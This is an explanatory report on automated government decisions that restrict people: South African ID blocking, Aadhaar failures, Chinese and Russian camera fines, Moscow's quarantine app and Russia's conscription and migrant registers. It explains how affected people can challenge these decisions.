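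Some of the suspicion had a basis. Before 1994 the apartheid-era "homelands" kept separate identity systems, and the department hired temporary workers to issue documents in a hurry for the first democratic election. Many people ended up with two identity numbers, or with somebody else's. But the grounds for blocking an individual could be very weak. Mutsila's *Relief for over 700,000 citizens* lists the shape of a vaccination scar, a foreign-sounding name and the inability to speak a particular local language.

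People usually discovered the block when they needed to use their ID number. Lawyers for Human Rights' *Home Affairs practice of “ID blocking” declared unconstitutional* (2024) says the organisation had helped more than 500 people in five years, and that none had received notice, written reasons or a chance to respond beforehand. The South African Human Rights Commission had recommended in 2018 that the department consult people before blocking their IDs.

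### How many people lost their numbers

Mutsila reports that the department had marked 29,000 documents in 2012 and more than a million by 2020. At the hearing in September 2023, the department said it had recently unblocked more than 1.8 million ID numbers and that about 702,000 remained blocked, which makes about 2.5 million in total. Mail & Guardian's *Court orders home affairs not to ‘block’ children’s IDs* (2024) put the number of people affected at about 800,000, which is close to the 702,000 still blocked but leaves out everyone whose number the department had already unblocked.

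None of these figures is a count of people, since one person may have two blocked numbers and two people may share one. They also omit children harmed by a parent's block, such as the triplets whose South African mother could not register their births for a year while officials investigated her.

### The ruling and its suspension

The department relied on section 19 of the Identification Act, which lets it seize an identity card that shows its holder's details incorrectly. The Act does not mention markers or blocks. Judge Elmarie van der Schyff accepted that blocking a number is the modern equivalent of seizing a card. But the department may seize a card only once it has found that the details are wrong, and no law allowed it to block a number while it was still investigating. She compared blocking with arrest, which is lawful only because a statute permits it in defined circumstances.

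The department had already conceded that its procedure before November 2022 was unfair, but it asked to keep the markers. It argued that banks rely on the register to detect fraud and that other countries had restricted South African travellers because false papers were easy to get. These are good reasons to investigate suspicious numbers but weaker ones for punishing people before investigating, particularly as the department could ask a court for permission to keep a dangerous number blocked.

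In January 2024 the judge declared it unlawful to block identity numbers without a fair procedure or before a final decision on the person's status. She suspended this declaration for 12 months so that the department could examine the blocks from before November 2022, obtain court orders to keep them, or lift them. The suspension did not cover new blocks. Before imposing a new block, the department must tell the person why it is investigating, hear them, reach a final decision and inform them of their right to reasons and to an appeal or review. She also ordered the department to unblock children's numbers immediately, unless it had finally revoked their parents' status.

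She declined to confirm Mazibuko's permanent residence, which is a matter for the immigration authorities, but barred the department from blocking her again before a final decision.

### What Home Affairs has done since

The department missed a 90-day deadline to deal with 165 people on lists from Lawyers for Human Rights and LegalWise, a legal insurer that had joined the case. In July 2024 it told the court that unblocking 90 clients of Lawyers for Human Rights would pose a security risk. By 10 September, three days before the hearing, it said it had unblocked "about" 94 people from the two lists. The sudden change makes it hard to believe that officials had assessed each person's risk before calling them a danger to the country. North Gauteng High Court's *Lawyers for Human Rights v Minister of Home Affairs and Another* (2024) records the department's figures, but the judge did not find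 it in contempt. According to Lawyers for Human Rights' *Home Affairs ordered to unblock IDs of LHR clients in 20 days* (2024), she gave it 20 days to finish.

The department sent letters to everyone else, but many of the addresses were useless. In August 2024 it published a notice in the Government Gazette giving people 30 days to explain why it should not cancel their documents. The department's *Home Affairs clamps down on ID fraud* (2024) presented the notice as a way to separate wrongly blocked people from real threats. Few people with a blocked number read the Gazette, and the department received only 3,054 emails.

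Further outreach brought 2,714 people to the department's offices. North Gauteng High Court's *Minister of Home Affairs and Another v Lawyers for Human Rights* (2025) reports that the department lifted about 124 markers, rejected 27 cases and traced 116 people as illegal immigrants, while 2,184 cases awaited documents. Officials had therefore lifted the markers in about 46% of the cases they had settled. People with strong evidence were probably more likely to come forward, so that rate is a poor guide to the 687,323 numbers still blocked at the time. The department classed about 490,667 of those as duplicates and 126,519 as belonging to illegal foreigners, which leaves about 70,000 without a stated category.

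The judge extended the suspension until 28 March 2027. She accepted that the department could not find many of the people concerned, and noted that Lawyers for Human Rights had lost touch with 52 of its clients. That is a fair reason for more time, but people the department can find are also waiting. In July 2025, hundreds of them marched to the department's headquarters (Sibiya, 2025, *Hundreds march in Pretoria in protest over blocked IDs*).

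In June 2026 the department began a national campaign that gave people until 10 July to appear at an office. SAnews' *Home Affairs launches campaign to resolve blocked ID numbers* (2026) reported that 2,202,368 ID numbers had been unblocked so far, and eNCA's *Over 300k SA IDs remain blocked, deadline looms to verify identities* (2026) reported that about 370,000 cases remained. The department warned that it might cancel the numbers of people who did not come. Cancelling them for that reason seems legally weak, because the 2024 order requires a decision on whether the recorded details are correct, and a person's absence does not show that the details are wrong.

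### Getting a South African number unblocked

The person should ask a Home Affairs office to state in writing which marker is on the number, and when and why an official placed it. The date matters because the suspension protects only blocks from before November 2022. If the department blocked the number later without a hearing, the person can already challenge the block in court. Anyone who missed the July deadline should still go to an office, since the department must follow a fair procedure before it cancels a number.

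The evidence a person needs depends on what the department suspects. Someone it believes is a foreigner needs proof of birth in South Africa or of a parent's citizenship. SAnews lists original birth certificates, clinic cards, hospital and primary school registers, parents' identity documents and letters from traditional authorities. Old school or hospital records are probably more convincing than a new affidavit from a relative, because they were not made for the dispute. A permanent resident should bring their residence permit and proof of where they were on the relevant dates, as Mazibuko did. Someone with a duplicate number needs to have their fingerprints taken again and to provide documents showing which number they have used.

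Lifting the block may not be enough to restore the person's identity. Lawyers for Human Rights told the court that an unblocked number is worthless if the register still links it to the wrong fingerprints. The person should ask the office to check the fingerprints, then try the number at a bank before relying on it.

GroundUp's *My parent's ID is blocked* advises that Home Affairs must let children, including adult children, apply for their own documents without waiting for a parent's case to be resolved. Their births must be registered first. A 2018 judgment requires officials to accept and consider an application for late registration even if some of the papers are missing.

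If the office does nothing, the person can ask the High Court to lift the block, a right the 2024 order expressly preserves. The usual 180-day limit applies, but van der Schyff excused Mazibuko's delay because the department's secrecy had contributed to it.

### Restoring an identity in the other states

In India, the remedy depends on the error code. UIDAI's codes include 300 for biometrics that do not match, 996 for a cancelled number and 997 for one that is suspended or otherwise inactive. A ration customer with code 300 should ask for the other fallbacks and then for an entry in the exceptions register. If the dealer refuses, the customer should write down the date and code and complain to the district grievance officer. UIDAI's website lists a person's recent authentication attempts, and this list is good evidence that the customer went to the shop and tried. Updating the fingerprints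 at an enrolment centre may prevent the next failure, unless the fingers are too worn to scan.

A holder whose Aadhaar check returns code 996 or 997 has to go to UIDAI, because neither the dealer nor the welfare department can reactivate a number. UIDAI's regulations let it deactivate a number and inform the holder afterwards, which the South African court would not have allowed. The holder should demand the reason, bring the original enrolment documents and offer a new biometric scan. If UIDAI does not respond, the High Court can order it to decide. Meanwhile, the holder can argue that the welfare department must accept other identification, citing the assurance that the Supreme Court relied on in 2018.

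A Brilian whom the civil registry has wrongly recorded as dead should start at the registry office with photo identification and a recent copy of their birth certificate. The registrar can correct an obvious clerical error, but other changes need a judge. The person must then take the correction to the tax authority, which manages taxpayer numbers, and to INSS, which can restart a pension and pay the arrears. Foreign residents whose biometrics INSS cannot validate may already have correct records, so they should instead ask for an in-person check of their documents and cite the federal prosecutors' recommendation.

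Russian civil registry offices can correct an entry that nobody disputes, and if they refuse, a court can annul the entry. In China, people ask the local police, who keep the household register, to correct an entry. If a court has declared a missing person dead, that person has to ask a court to revoke the declaration, because the police cannot overrule it.

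## Contesting a fine issued from camera or phone data in China and Russia

Russian traffic cameras recorded more than 214 million violations in 2025, and the fines totalled 206 billion roubles, according to www1.ru (2026). A fine usually costs far less than a lost pension, so many people probably pay without checking the photograph. But an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 214,000 wrongful fines a year.

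A person can dispute such a fine on four grounds. The reading may be wrong, for example because the software misread a muddy number plate. The device may be faulty, or the sign may be hidden behind a tree. The rule may also not fit the circumstances, as when a driver crosses a red light to make way for an ambulance. Chinese law requires the police to meet several conditions before using a camera's evidence, while Russian law presumes that the car's owner is responsible unless the owner proves otherwise.

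### Article 41 of China's penalty law

China revised its Administrative Penalty Law in January 2021, and the revision took effect that July. Article 41 sets conditions for penalties based on "electronic monitoring equipment", such as traffic cameras (English text in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)*, 2021).

An authority must use the equipment in accordance with "laws and administrative regulations". Read literally, this requires a national statute or a regulation from the central government. Li (李) reads it more loosely and would also accept ministry and local government rules, partly because strict control would slow the development of digital government. This reading favours the authorities, but a driver whose fine rests only on a city's own rule can still argue for the literal one.

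The equipment must also pass a legal and a technical review to confirm that it meets the relevant standards, is reasonably placed and is clearly marked. A driver can ask for the records of both reviews. Article 41 does not require an outside reviewer, so the police may have approved their own camera.

The authority must publish the equipment's location, so drivers have a simple argument against the fine if the place named in the notice is not on the published list.

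The most important condition is that the record must be "authentic, clear, complete and accurate". The authority must review it before using it, and cannot base a penalty on a record that nobody reviewed or that failed the review. Chinese drivers are thus entitled to a check before the fine, whereas Brazil's data-protection law does not guarantee a human reviewer even after a refusal. But Article 41 does not define how careful the review must be, and an officer who approves 900 photographs an hour spends four seconds on each. Another article requires authorities to record the whole penalty process, so a driver can ask who reviewed the photograph and when.

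The authority must then notify the person "in a timely manner". Article 41 sets no number of days, but a 2020 regulation from the Ministry of Public Security gives traffic police ten days to review a record and, once they enter it in their system, five more to notify the driver or owner. If notice comes late, a dashboard camera may have already recorded over the footage that would clear the driver. Li adds that drivers who do not know about a violation may keep repeating it and may lose the chance to avoid a parking fine by moving the car.

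The authority must make it easy to look up the record and reply to it, and may not restrict the right to reply, even indirectly. Under another article, it must accept a defence that proves true and may not increase the penalty because the person offered a defence.

Many drivers handle their fines in 12123, the traffic police's app, where they can pay within minutes. Li argues that the app reduces people's procedural rights, so a ministry regulation is not enough to authorise it. Li also considers users' consent insufficient, because few people read the long terms or understand what they are giving up. The objection about consent is sound, since someone who taps "confirm" to clear a notification has not seriously considered whether to give up a defence.

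### Objection, reconsideration and lawsuit

A driver in China should object before the police issue a decision, through the app or at a traffic police office. The 2020 regulation requires the police to delete a record in several situations, including when someone else used the car's plate number, the traffic signals contradicted each other, or the image does not clearly show the car and the violation. The penalty law also bars a penalty if the person can prove they were not at fault, unless another law provides otherwise.

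If the police impose the fine anyway, the driver has 60 days to request administrative reconsideration, which is free. Under the Administrative Reconsideration Law, which China revised in 2023, the reviewer can cancel a fine for being unreasonable, even if it is lawful. The application normally goes to the local government rather than to a higher police office. For camera fines, the driver can instead submit it to the police who issued the fine, and they must forward it within five days if they decide to keep the fine. A simplified procedure for small cases generally gives the reviewer 30 days to decide instead of the usual 60.

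Since January 2024, people in China have had to apply for reconsideration before suing over a penalty that an officer imposed on the spot. Police often process camera fines of up to 200 yuan (about $28) under the same summary procedure, so the requirement probably applies to those fines too. The driver then has 15 days from receiving the reconsideration decision to sue. Where reconsideration is optional, a person can go directly to court within six months. The court fee is 50 yuan, a quarter of a 200-yuan fine, and the driver may also lose a day's work. Either side can appeal within 15 days of the judgment.

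In China, the fine is due within 15 days, and challenging it does not suspend the duty to pay. Late payment adds a surcharge of up to 3% of the fine per day, or six yuan on a 200-yuan fine. The surcharge is capped at the amount of the fine, which it reaches after 34 days at the maximum rate. No surcharge accrues during reconsideration or a lawsuit.

Paying does not end the right to challenge the fine. In the eastern Chinese city of Linyi, a driver paid a 200 yuan fine online for running a red light almost 11 months earlier, and asked for reconsideration six days after paying. The driver argued that a lorry had blocked the view of the lights. According to Linyi city government's *行政复议决定书 临政复决字〔2024〕52号* (2024), the police replied that the driver should have slowed down and checked. The city accepted the application despite the payment and decided the case.

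Linyi city government's *行政复议决定书 临政复决字〔2024〕63号* (2024) describes another driver, who turned right from a straight-ahead lane because vehicles near a street market had blocked the turning lane. The police answered that other cars had turned from the correct lane, and that the driver had viewed the pictures online and accepted the violation the next day. Drivers should object before accepting anything in the app, even though acceptance did not prevent this driver's application. They should also ask for the video, because a still photograph may leave out the obstruction. The video can also help the police, however. When a third driver blamed an electric bicycle for running a red light, the police answered that the bicycle had been waiting at the crossing.

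### A horn, a hidden sign and a badly marked fork

Shanghai police fined a driver surnamed He 100 yuan after their equipment recorded a horn at a crossroads where the city bans honking. The device had produced a picture with an oval mark showing the source of the sound, and the driver claimed that someone had added the mark. Ke reports in *Driver told to pull in his horns* that the police said the system had made it automatically, and that the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court rejected the driver's appeal.

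The oval was the evidence that connected the sound with his car, and the reply that the machine drew it did little to show that it marked the right one. Software can mark the wrong car, particularly when several are waiting close together. A record of the device's tests at a busy crossroads would have been better evidence. A driver with the same problem today should ask for the technical review that Article 41 requires.

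In 2018 police in Chongqing fined a driver surnamed Qin 200 yuan for turning right into a road that led to a primary school. They had put no sign at the junction. A "No Entry" sign stood on the ground about 30 metres up the side road, on the left, so Qin saw it only after turning. He lost in the local court in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020. China Daily's *Law reinforces supervision of administrative acts* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court chose the case as one of seven to mark ten years of the revised Administrative Procedure Law.

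Qin had unusually good evidence, because surveillance data showed that police had fined 5,814 vehicles for the same mistake in less than two years. When thousands of drivers make the same mistake, the sign is probably the problem. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, supported the ruling because Chinese courts can revoke administrative acts that are "clearly inappropriate". The appeal court also sent recommendations to the traffic authorities, who corrected the signs. The other drivers did not automatically get refunds when Qin won, and most of them had probably missed the deadline to sue by then.

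A drone video from April 2021 seemed to show 27 vehicles breaking the rules in three minutes at a motorway fork in Foshan, in southern China. China Daily quotes a driver who complained that the fork had no dotted lines where cars in the left lanes could legally change lanes. An illegal lane change usually brings a 200-yuan fine and three penalty points, so four such violations use up a driver's 12 points for the year.

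An online rumour put the number of drivers caught there at more than 624,000. The police denied this and said it was 184,373, according to Zheng (2021). If every driver paid 200 yuan, the lower figure would mean almost 37 million yuan in fines. The provincial government sent a task force, and the police added dotted lines, another lane and clearer signs. The police also planned to correct the fines, according to Global Times' *Traffic police to rectify fines for drivers over improper highway road signs*.

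Publicity brought results faster in Foshan than the courts had in Chongqing, but few junctions are filmed by a drone and become a national scandal. Article 41, which took effect three months later, requires cameras to be placed reasonably but does not oblige the police to re-examine one that catches an extraordinary number of people. A driver who suspects a bad road sign can file an information request for the number of fines issued from that camera, which may be the best evidence in the case.

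### Has anyone in China sued over an automated decision?

The Shanghai and Chongqing drivers both went to court over fines based on surveillance equipment. Wang's 2026 claim that no citizen had yet sued over an automated administrative decision is therefore correct only if these fines don't count as such decisions.

Li counts traffic cameras and the 12123 app as automated administration, although officers still review the records. By that definition, both drivers sued over automated administration, and Wang is wrong. If the term covers only decisions made without an official, Wang may be right. But Wang also writes that Chinese agencies already partly automate their decisions, which makes the narrower definition harder to defend.

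If the test is whether software decided the case in practice, a fine counts as solely automated when no officer examined the record. A fine that an officer approved without examining the record also breaks Article 41. China's data-protection law gives people the right to refuse a solely automated decision, but this right is little help in contesting a fine because the police will point to the officer's review.

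Wang seems to be right that Chinese courts have not decided how far software may replace an official. The case of the driver He concerned an oval mark, and Qin's concerned a badly placed sign. Neither driver appears to have argued that no human had made the decision.

### The Russian owner's burden

Russian authorities issue camera fines without the driver or owner present. For other offences, an official normally writes a report first, which gives the person a chance to respond. The Code of Administrative Offences removes that step when an automatic device records a traffic violation, and the authority sends the owner a finished order. Because a federal code authorises this, the ban on solely automated decisions in Russia's personal-data law gives drivers little protection.

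People accused of administrative offences in Russia do not normally have to prove their innocence, but the code makes an exception for camera fines. The car's owner is presumed responsible, but can escape the fine by showing that someone else had the car or that it had been stolen.

In 2010 the Constitutional Court accepted this exception, reasoning that the state still has to prove that the violation occurred and that an owner can challenge the order by showing that someone else was driving. This is reasonable for a private car, since the owner usually knows who borrowed it. The burden is heavier for someone who rents out lorries, because the fines are much larger and the owner depends on another business for proof.

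On 30 April 2024, the last day of a spring limit on heavy loads, an automatic weighing station in Yaroslavl region measured 13.984 tonnes on three axles of Aleksandr Vishnyakov's lorry. The limit was six tonnes. An inspector fined him 400,000 roubles (about $5,000), and he appealed as far as the Russian Supreme Court, in *Постановление № 8-АД25-5-К2* (2025).

Vishnyakov argued that he had leased the lorry to someone else. The Supreme Court's guidance lists a lease and an insurance policy naming another driver as possible evidence, and he supplied both, along with waybills and invoices. The courts doubted the lease because the lessee paid no rent until 2 July, six days after the fine. They also noted that Vishnyakov had not told the authority about the other user in time. Their suspicion was understandable, since any haulier could write a lease after receiving a fine. But the case shows that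 an owner can't rely on the listed documents alone. Owners who rent out a vehicle can protect themselves better by collecting the rent by bank transfer as it falls due and naming the user as soon as a fine arrives.

He also argued that the weighing station was faulty. The regional roads ministry told the district judge that it had found no malfunction that day, though an independent test would have been better evidence. The Supreme Court added that even a larger margin of error could not explain such a heavy load. This was convincing, because the 400,000-rouble fine applied above nine tonnes and the station would therefore have had to overstate the weight by about 55%.

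A measurement error would have mattered more in Gennady Bulatetsky's case. His lorry was recorded at 5.202 tonnes on one axle and 4.869 on another, against a limit of four. His fine of 350,000 roubles applied above 4.8 tonnes, so an overstatement of about 8% would have been enough to change the result. But he argued only that he had leased the lorry out. The Russian Supreme Court, in *Постановление №38-АД25-11-К1* (2025), held that an owner "is obliged to present evidence of his innocence" and upheld the fine 19 months after the inspector had imposed it.

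Vishnyakov won on one point. The Constitutional Court had held in November 2024 that every order must state where the person can appeal, and his order did not name the court. Almost a year after the district court rejected his appeal, the Supreme Court corrected the order by adding that court's name.

Vehicle owners in Russia have ten days from receiving an order to appeal to a higher official or a district court, and the appeal is free. They can also file it through Gosuslugi, the state services portal, according to the Interior Ministry in *Za Rulem*'s *МВД ответило на вопрос об ошибочных штрафах с камер* (2026). A 25% discount for early payment, worth about 188 roubles on a 750-rouble speeding fine, gives people a reason to pay rather than appeal.

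### No count of cancelled fines

Nobody can calculate how often Russian camera fines are wrong. In November 2026 the Interior Ministry said it did not collect statistics on cancelled fines, according to Autonews' *МВД ответило на вопрос об ошибочных штрафах с дорожных камер* (2026). The state does track the number and value of fines, but these figures don't measure the cameras' accuracy. According to www1.ru, the number of cases fell from almost 237 million in 2024 to 214 million in 2025, while the total value of fines rose by 38%. The average fine therefore rose from about 630 roubles to 960, which fits the large increase in many traffic fines in January 2025. Drivers paid 153 billion of the 206 billion roubles in fines issued in 2025.

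Some errors are easy to recognise. A lawyer in *Za Rulem*'s *Как отменить штраф за нарушение ПДД, которого не было* (2026) explains how to contest violations that never happened, such as when a camera mistakes a car's shadow for the car. In August 2026 drivers near Moscow received five-year-old fines. Moskva 24's *Baza* (2026) reports that most of the orders contained no photograph and did not identify the place or the rule. An owner who does not know where the alleged violation took place cannot prove who was driving.

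In other cases the reading is correct but the fine is still unfair. In the summer of 2026, cameras fined drivers who stopped in no-parking zones while queuing for petrol. An Interior Ministry spokeswoman announced in July that the authorities had switched off the cameras concerned. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Проверка слуха* (2026) explains that owners still had to contest the fines they had already received, and could argue that they had stopped out of necessity. But if the state accepts that these fines should not have been issued, it could cancel them itself, since it knows which cameras were involved and when.

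The Interior Ministry was more cautious about a plan to use cameras to fine drivers without compulsory insurance. The plan relies on data matching, because the camera reads only the plate and a database shows whether the car is insured. In August 2026 the minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, told a meeting with the president that the insurers' databases did not match the ministry's registers and asked for a delay, according to RuNews24's *МВД встало на защиту водителей* (2026). A delay would spare insured drivers from having to appeal fines caused by database errors. The same month, the ruling party, United Russia, proposed a simpler online service where drivers could examine a mistaken fine, contest it and claim a refund, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Помощь водителям* (2026).

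### Fines for missing a selfie

In April 2020 Moscow began using a phone app called Social Monitoring to enforce home quarantine for people with Covid-19 or similar symptoms. The app tracked the phone's location and prompted users to send selfies at random times. The system automatically fined users 4,000 roubles, then about $56, for missing a request. By 20 May, 60,000 residents had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). Thirty per cent of the people fined had received more than one.

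Requiring selfies made sense, because a patient could otherwise leave the phone at home and go out, but a missing selfie does not prove that the patient went anywhere. Some requests came at night, and people woke up to a fine. Others tried to respond, but the picture froze or would not send. Irina Karabulatova, who had not left her bed for more than a year because of a disability, was fined after she failed to install the app, which the doctor had told her she probably did not need.

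Marina Khublarova was fined twice for 30 April, once for leaving her flat and once for not sending a photo. An ambulance had taken her to hospital that day. Luxmoore, in *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*, also reports that another user received fines totalling 24,000 roubles, though he insisted he had been careful to stay indoors.

The head of Moscow's IT department claimed that "no fines were issued by mistake". Khublarova's fine for leaving home in an ambulance is hard to reconcile with that claim. Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council urged officials to cancel all the fines, according to NDTV. Three petitions against the app collected over 94,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had installed it by late May.

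Some users went to court. Moscow does not appear to have published how many of them won or how many fines it annulled, so the documented cases show that errors occurred but not how common they were. Users had a good legal argument that the city should have had to prove they broke the rules, and a failed upload is poor proof of that. The exception to the presumption of innocence, as the Supreme Court quotes it in Bulatetsky's case, covers offences involving vehicles and land, not quarantine.

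Proving that a fine was wrong could also be difficult. A hospital record could clear Khublarova, but someone whose picture froze needed the server's logs to show that the phone had tried to send it. In June 2020 Moscow's mayor promised to destroy the app's data after the emergency. This would protect users' privacy, but anyone still appealing would lose the logs unless the city kept a copy for the court.

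### What a person can dispute

| | Chinese traffic camera | Russian traffic camera | Social Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes; the police must review the record and prove the violation | Yes, but the owner must prove that someone else had the vehicle | Yes, but the city held the logs |
| Device | Yes; the driver can ask for the legal and technical reviews | Yes; a fault matters most when the reading is close to a legal limit | Difficult without the logs or a recording of the screen |
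| Sign or notice | Yes; Qin won on this ground | Yes, if the sign was missing or misleading | Yes; small print on a form mentioned the app but not what triggered a fine |
| Rule | A court can cancel a clearly inappropriate fine, but not annul a regulation | Necessity is a defence, as in the petrol queues | Illness or an ambulance could excuse a missed request |

Challenging the rule itself is usually least likely to succeed. In December 2020 Russia's Constitutional Court upheld a stay-at-home order that the governor of Moscow region had issued that spring, so arguing that the city of Moscow had no power to keep people indoors would probably have failed too. Someone who did not dispute the quarantine but had a hospital record for the hour of the missed selfie had a much better case.

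## Lifting an automatic restriction in Russia and China

A Russian driver who overturns a camera fine gets the money back, but a man whom border guards turn away because of an electronic draft summons has missed his flight before anyone looks at his papers. Such restrictions are a form of pressure, since they take effect before the person can respond and usually end when he complies. Someone restricted by mistake needs the block lifted within hours or days, but most procedures in Russia and China take longer.

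### Russia's summons register

Russian enlistment offices used to hand a man his summons in person and have him sign for it, so he could avoid it by not answering the door. A law of April 2023 closed this gap with an electronic register of summonses and a second register of everyone liable for military service. The second register combines a man's address, job, education, health, property, tax and pension records, and court history, according to *Electronic military register*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA). A Don State Technical University summary of the law explains that enlistment offices compile this register automatically from state databases.

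The system started in three regions in November 2024. Reports date its full launch anywhere from May 2025 to March 2026.

In IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025), a 28-year-old traveller says he received a summons on 8 September 2025 to attend a medical examination on 22 October. If he ignored the summons, the timeline would be as follows.

| Date | Event | Consequence |
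|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The office posts the summons in the register | He may not leave Russia |
| 15 September | Seven days have passed | The summons counts as served, even if he never opened it |
| 22 October | Date of the examination | If he attends, the restrictions should end |
| 11 November | Twenty days have passed since the missed examination | Further bans begin |

The further bans cover driving, taking out loans, registering property or a vehicle, and registering as a sole trader. According to *Restrictions after an electronic summons*, on the company blog of ateo.digital, the register sends the man's status to the tax service, the property register, the traffic police and banks, which apply the bans automatically. A 2023 Interior Ministry order similarly bases the driving ban on a decision "formed" in the register.

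The exit ban is an automated decision even when an official chose to send the summons, because nobody has to consider whether the man summoned is trying to avoid the army. He might have booked a week's holiday that ends a month before his examination.

Artem Klyga, a lawyer with the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, told EUAA that the authorities had not yet applied the later bans in October 2025. But by August 2026, at least one man's entry in the register listed measures besides the exit ban.

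### When the exit ban begins

The table follows EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* and IStories, which both date the exit ban from the day the office issues the summons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Conscripted Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) dates it from when the summons counts as served, seven days later. Article 7.1 of the military-service law governs these measures. A man whom guards stop during those seven days should quote its wording on the starting date in his complaint, because they stopped him too early if the ban begins only on service.

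The confusion may come from the rules on when a summons counts as delivered. Meduza's *Russian State Duma introduces legislation to ban citizens from leaving country* (2023) describes a bill that barred men from leaving the country after they received a summons, until they reported to the office. According to ostro.info's *Russia adopted a law on electronic draft notices* (2023), which cites the state news agency TASS, an electronic summons would count as delivered once it reached the man's personal account, and the seven days were only a fallback. A man with an account would then be served and barred from leaving on the first day. But the regional news site Yuzhny Federalny (2026) gives seven days for summonses sent through the Gosuslugi portal as well.

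Border guards seem to enforce the ban from the day a summons is posted. IStories published the 28-year-old's story on 12 September, three days before his summons would have counted as served.

### Errors at the border

The officers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport told him that the ban was in their database, that there was "nothing they can do", and that it was the first such case they had seen. The ban may well have been lawful, since he was of conscription age and had a summons. The notice he posted online did not name the enlistment office that had imposed the ban, which weakens the case as evidence and led the Movement of Conscientious Objectors to suspect a fake. If the notice was real, the omission was a serious fault, because he would not have known where to complain.

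A case a year later involved a clearer error. On 2 September 2026, a 24-year-old reservist from Rostov region tried to fly abroad from Krasnodar, and border guards gave him a written notice that his right to leave was restricted. He had answered a summons in November 2025, and the office had pasted a mobilisation order into his papers during the visit, but the register still listed him as "did not appear". The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026), which took the case from the exiled aid group Idite Lesom, adds that he had seen no notice of a ban in the register before the trip.

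His case may involve a second error. He had completed his compulsory service in 2024, and IStories writes that the exit ban applies only to men aged 18 to 30 who are subject to conscription and have no deferment or exemption. Idite Lesom had also assumed that electronic summonses did not restrict reservists, but it warned against concluding from one case that the state now bars all of them.

The group heard from 73 conscripts who tried to cross the border between 18 and 31 August 2026. Guards let 50 leave and stopped 23, The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reports. Those stopped were almost a third of the total, but the share among all travelling conscripts is probably much lower, because men who expect trouble or have just had it are the most likely to write to such a group. The figure is also not an error rate, since some of the 23 may have ignored a valid summons.

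Individual cases show that the public register and the border guards' database do not always match. One man checked the register before a flight to Yerevan and found no ban, but the guards stopped him, and the ban appeared in the register a few minutes later. Another left by land for Kazakhstan although his register entry listed an exit ban and other measures. A third man, from Novosibirsk, learned of his summons only when guards turned him back. The enlistment office then lifted the restrictions, but two days later the guards stopped him again because their screen still showed the ban.

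The restriction can also lead to the refusal of a foreign passport. A 25-year-old named Konstantin applied for one and was refused two weeks later, on the ground that an enlistment office had temporarily restricted his right to leave the country. He says he last visited the office in his tenth year of school and has received no notice from it since. Mikhail Liberov, a lawyer with the aid group Shkola Prizyvnika, told The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) that a ban for missing a summons is not a lawful ground for refusing a passport, and that a man whom no draft board has called up should appeal. The paper's English edition, however, had listed passport refusal among the legal consequences of failing to report, so an applicant should ask the passport office to cite the provision it relied on.

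### Challenging the ban

The quickest way for a man to end the restrictions is to go to the enlistment office, which is supposed to lift them within a day of his visit. This is a reasonable remedy for someone who overlooked a summons to update his address, but a poor one for a conscript who disputes his summons, because the office that corrects his record can also send him to a medical board the same morning. The state relies on the restrictions to bring men in. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026) explains that evading a mobilisation summons is still not a crime, although the maximum fine for missing any summons rose tenfold in 2023, to 30,000 roubles.

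The Movement of Conscientious Objectors advises men to challenge the summons as well as the restriction. If a man wins only against the restriction, the summons can lead to a new restriction.

He should first save an extract from the register showing its date and time, and keep the written notice that border guards must give him. His complaint to the enlistment office should then dispute a specific fact. The reservist from Rostov region can point to the mobilisation order in his papers, which he could not have received if he had stayed away. Someone with a deferment needs the decision that granted it, and someone who missed the appointment for a good reason, such as illness or a relative's funeral, needs a certificate for that date.

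If the office refuses or does not answer, he can complain to the regional military commissariat or a prosecutor, and he can sue within the usual three months. Suing does not automatically suspend the restriction. The procedural code lets a judge suspend a contested decision while the case continues, so he should ask for this in the claim and attach his tickets, residence permit or employment contract. One of the men who wrote to Idite Lesom had lived in Indonesia for several years and came to Russia for a two-week visit. Without a suspension, he could lose his home in Indonesia long before a final judgment.

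Neither the courts nor the Defence Ministry appears to have published how many men have challenged exit bans or how the cases ended. By late 2026 the best-documented correction was the one in Novosibirsk, which the enlistment office made itself and which failed at the airport. A man whose ban is cancelled should therefore ask for written confirmation that the office has sent the cancellation to the border service, and carry it with him. Guards who rely on their computer records may still refuse him, but the confirmation makes a second complaint much easier to prove.

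A conscript may still be unable to travel after the ban ends, because he may not have his passport. Since December 2023, people barred from leaving Russia have had five working days to hand in their international passports for storage. Новая газета Европа (2023) reports that a conscript must present his military identity card to get the passport back. Many conscripts do not have that card yet.

The government's case for the system is mostly administrative. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the changes would make military registration "modern, efficient and convenient", according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System*. Another official aim is to stop men from evading summonses. A state that conscripts people needs a way to summon those who hide, and an electronic notice is fairer than a system that catches only those who answer the door. This supports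 counting the summons as served, but it does not explain why a man should lose the right to travel six weeks before his appointment, or why an airport officer cannot telephone the enlistment office when the man has proof that he attended.

### The register of controlled persons

In February 2025 Russia opened another register, for foreigners whom the Interior Ministry considers to have no legal right to stay in the country. A listed person may not buy property, drive, marry or move house without permission, and the police can deport them. Banks block their accounts apart from a small monthly allowance. These consequences begin as soon as the person is listed, before any court has examined their status.

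Kommersant (2026) reports that the interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, told the upper house of parliament on 10 November 2026 that the register held 820,000 people, 120,000 of them minors. A minor may be on the register because a parent let a document lapse, and an adult has to discover and correct the entry.

Kolokoltsev defended the tighter controls with crime figures. Foreigners committed 20,000 crimes in the first nine months of 2026, 40% fewer than a year earlier. The number of foreigners entering Russia fell by only 10%, to about 7 million, so fewer arrivals alone probably do not explain the drop in crime. But the register was already open for most of the earlier period, and Russia tightened other migration rules too. The figures also do not measure the register's accuracy, since crime could fall even if 50,000 of the people on it had a right to be in Russia.

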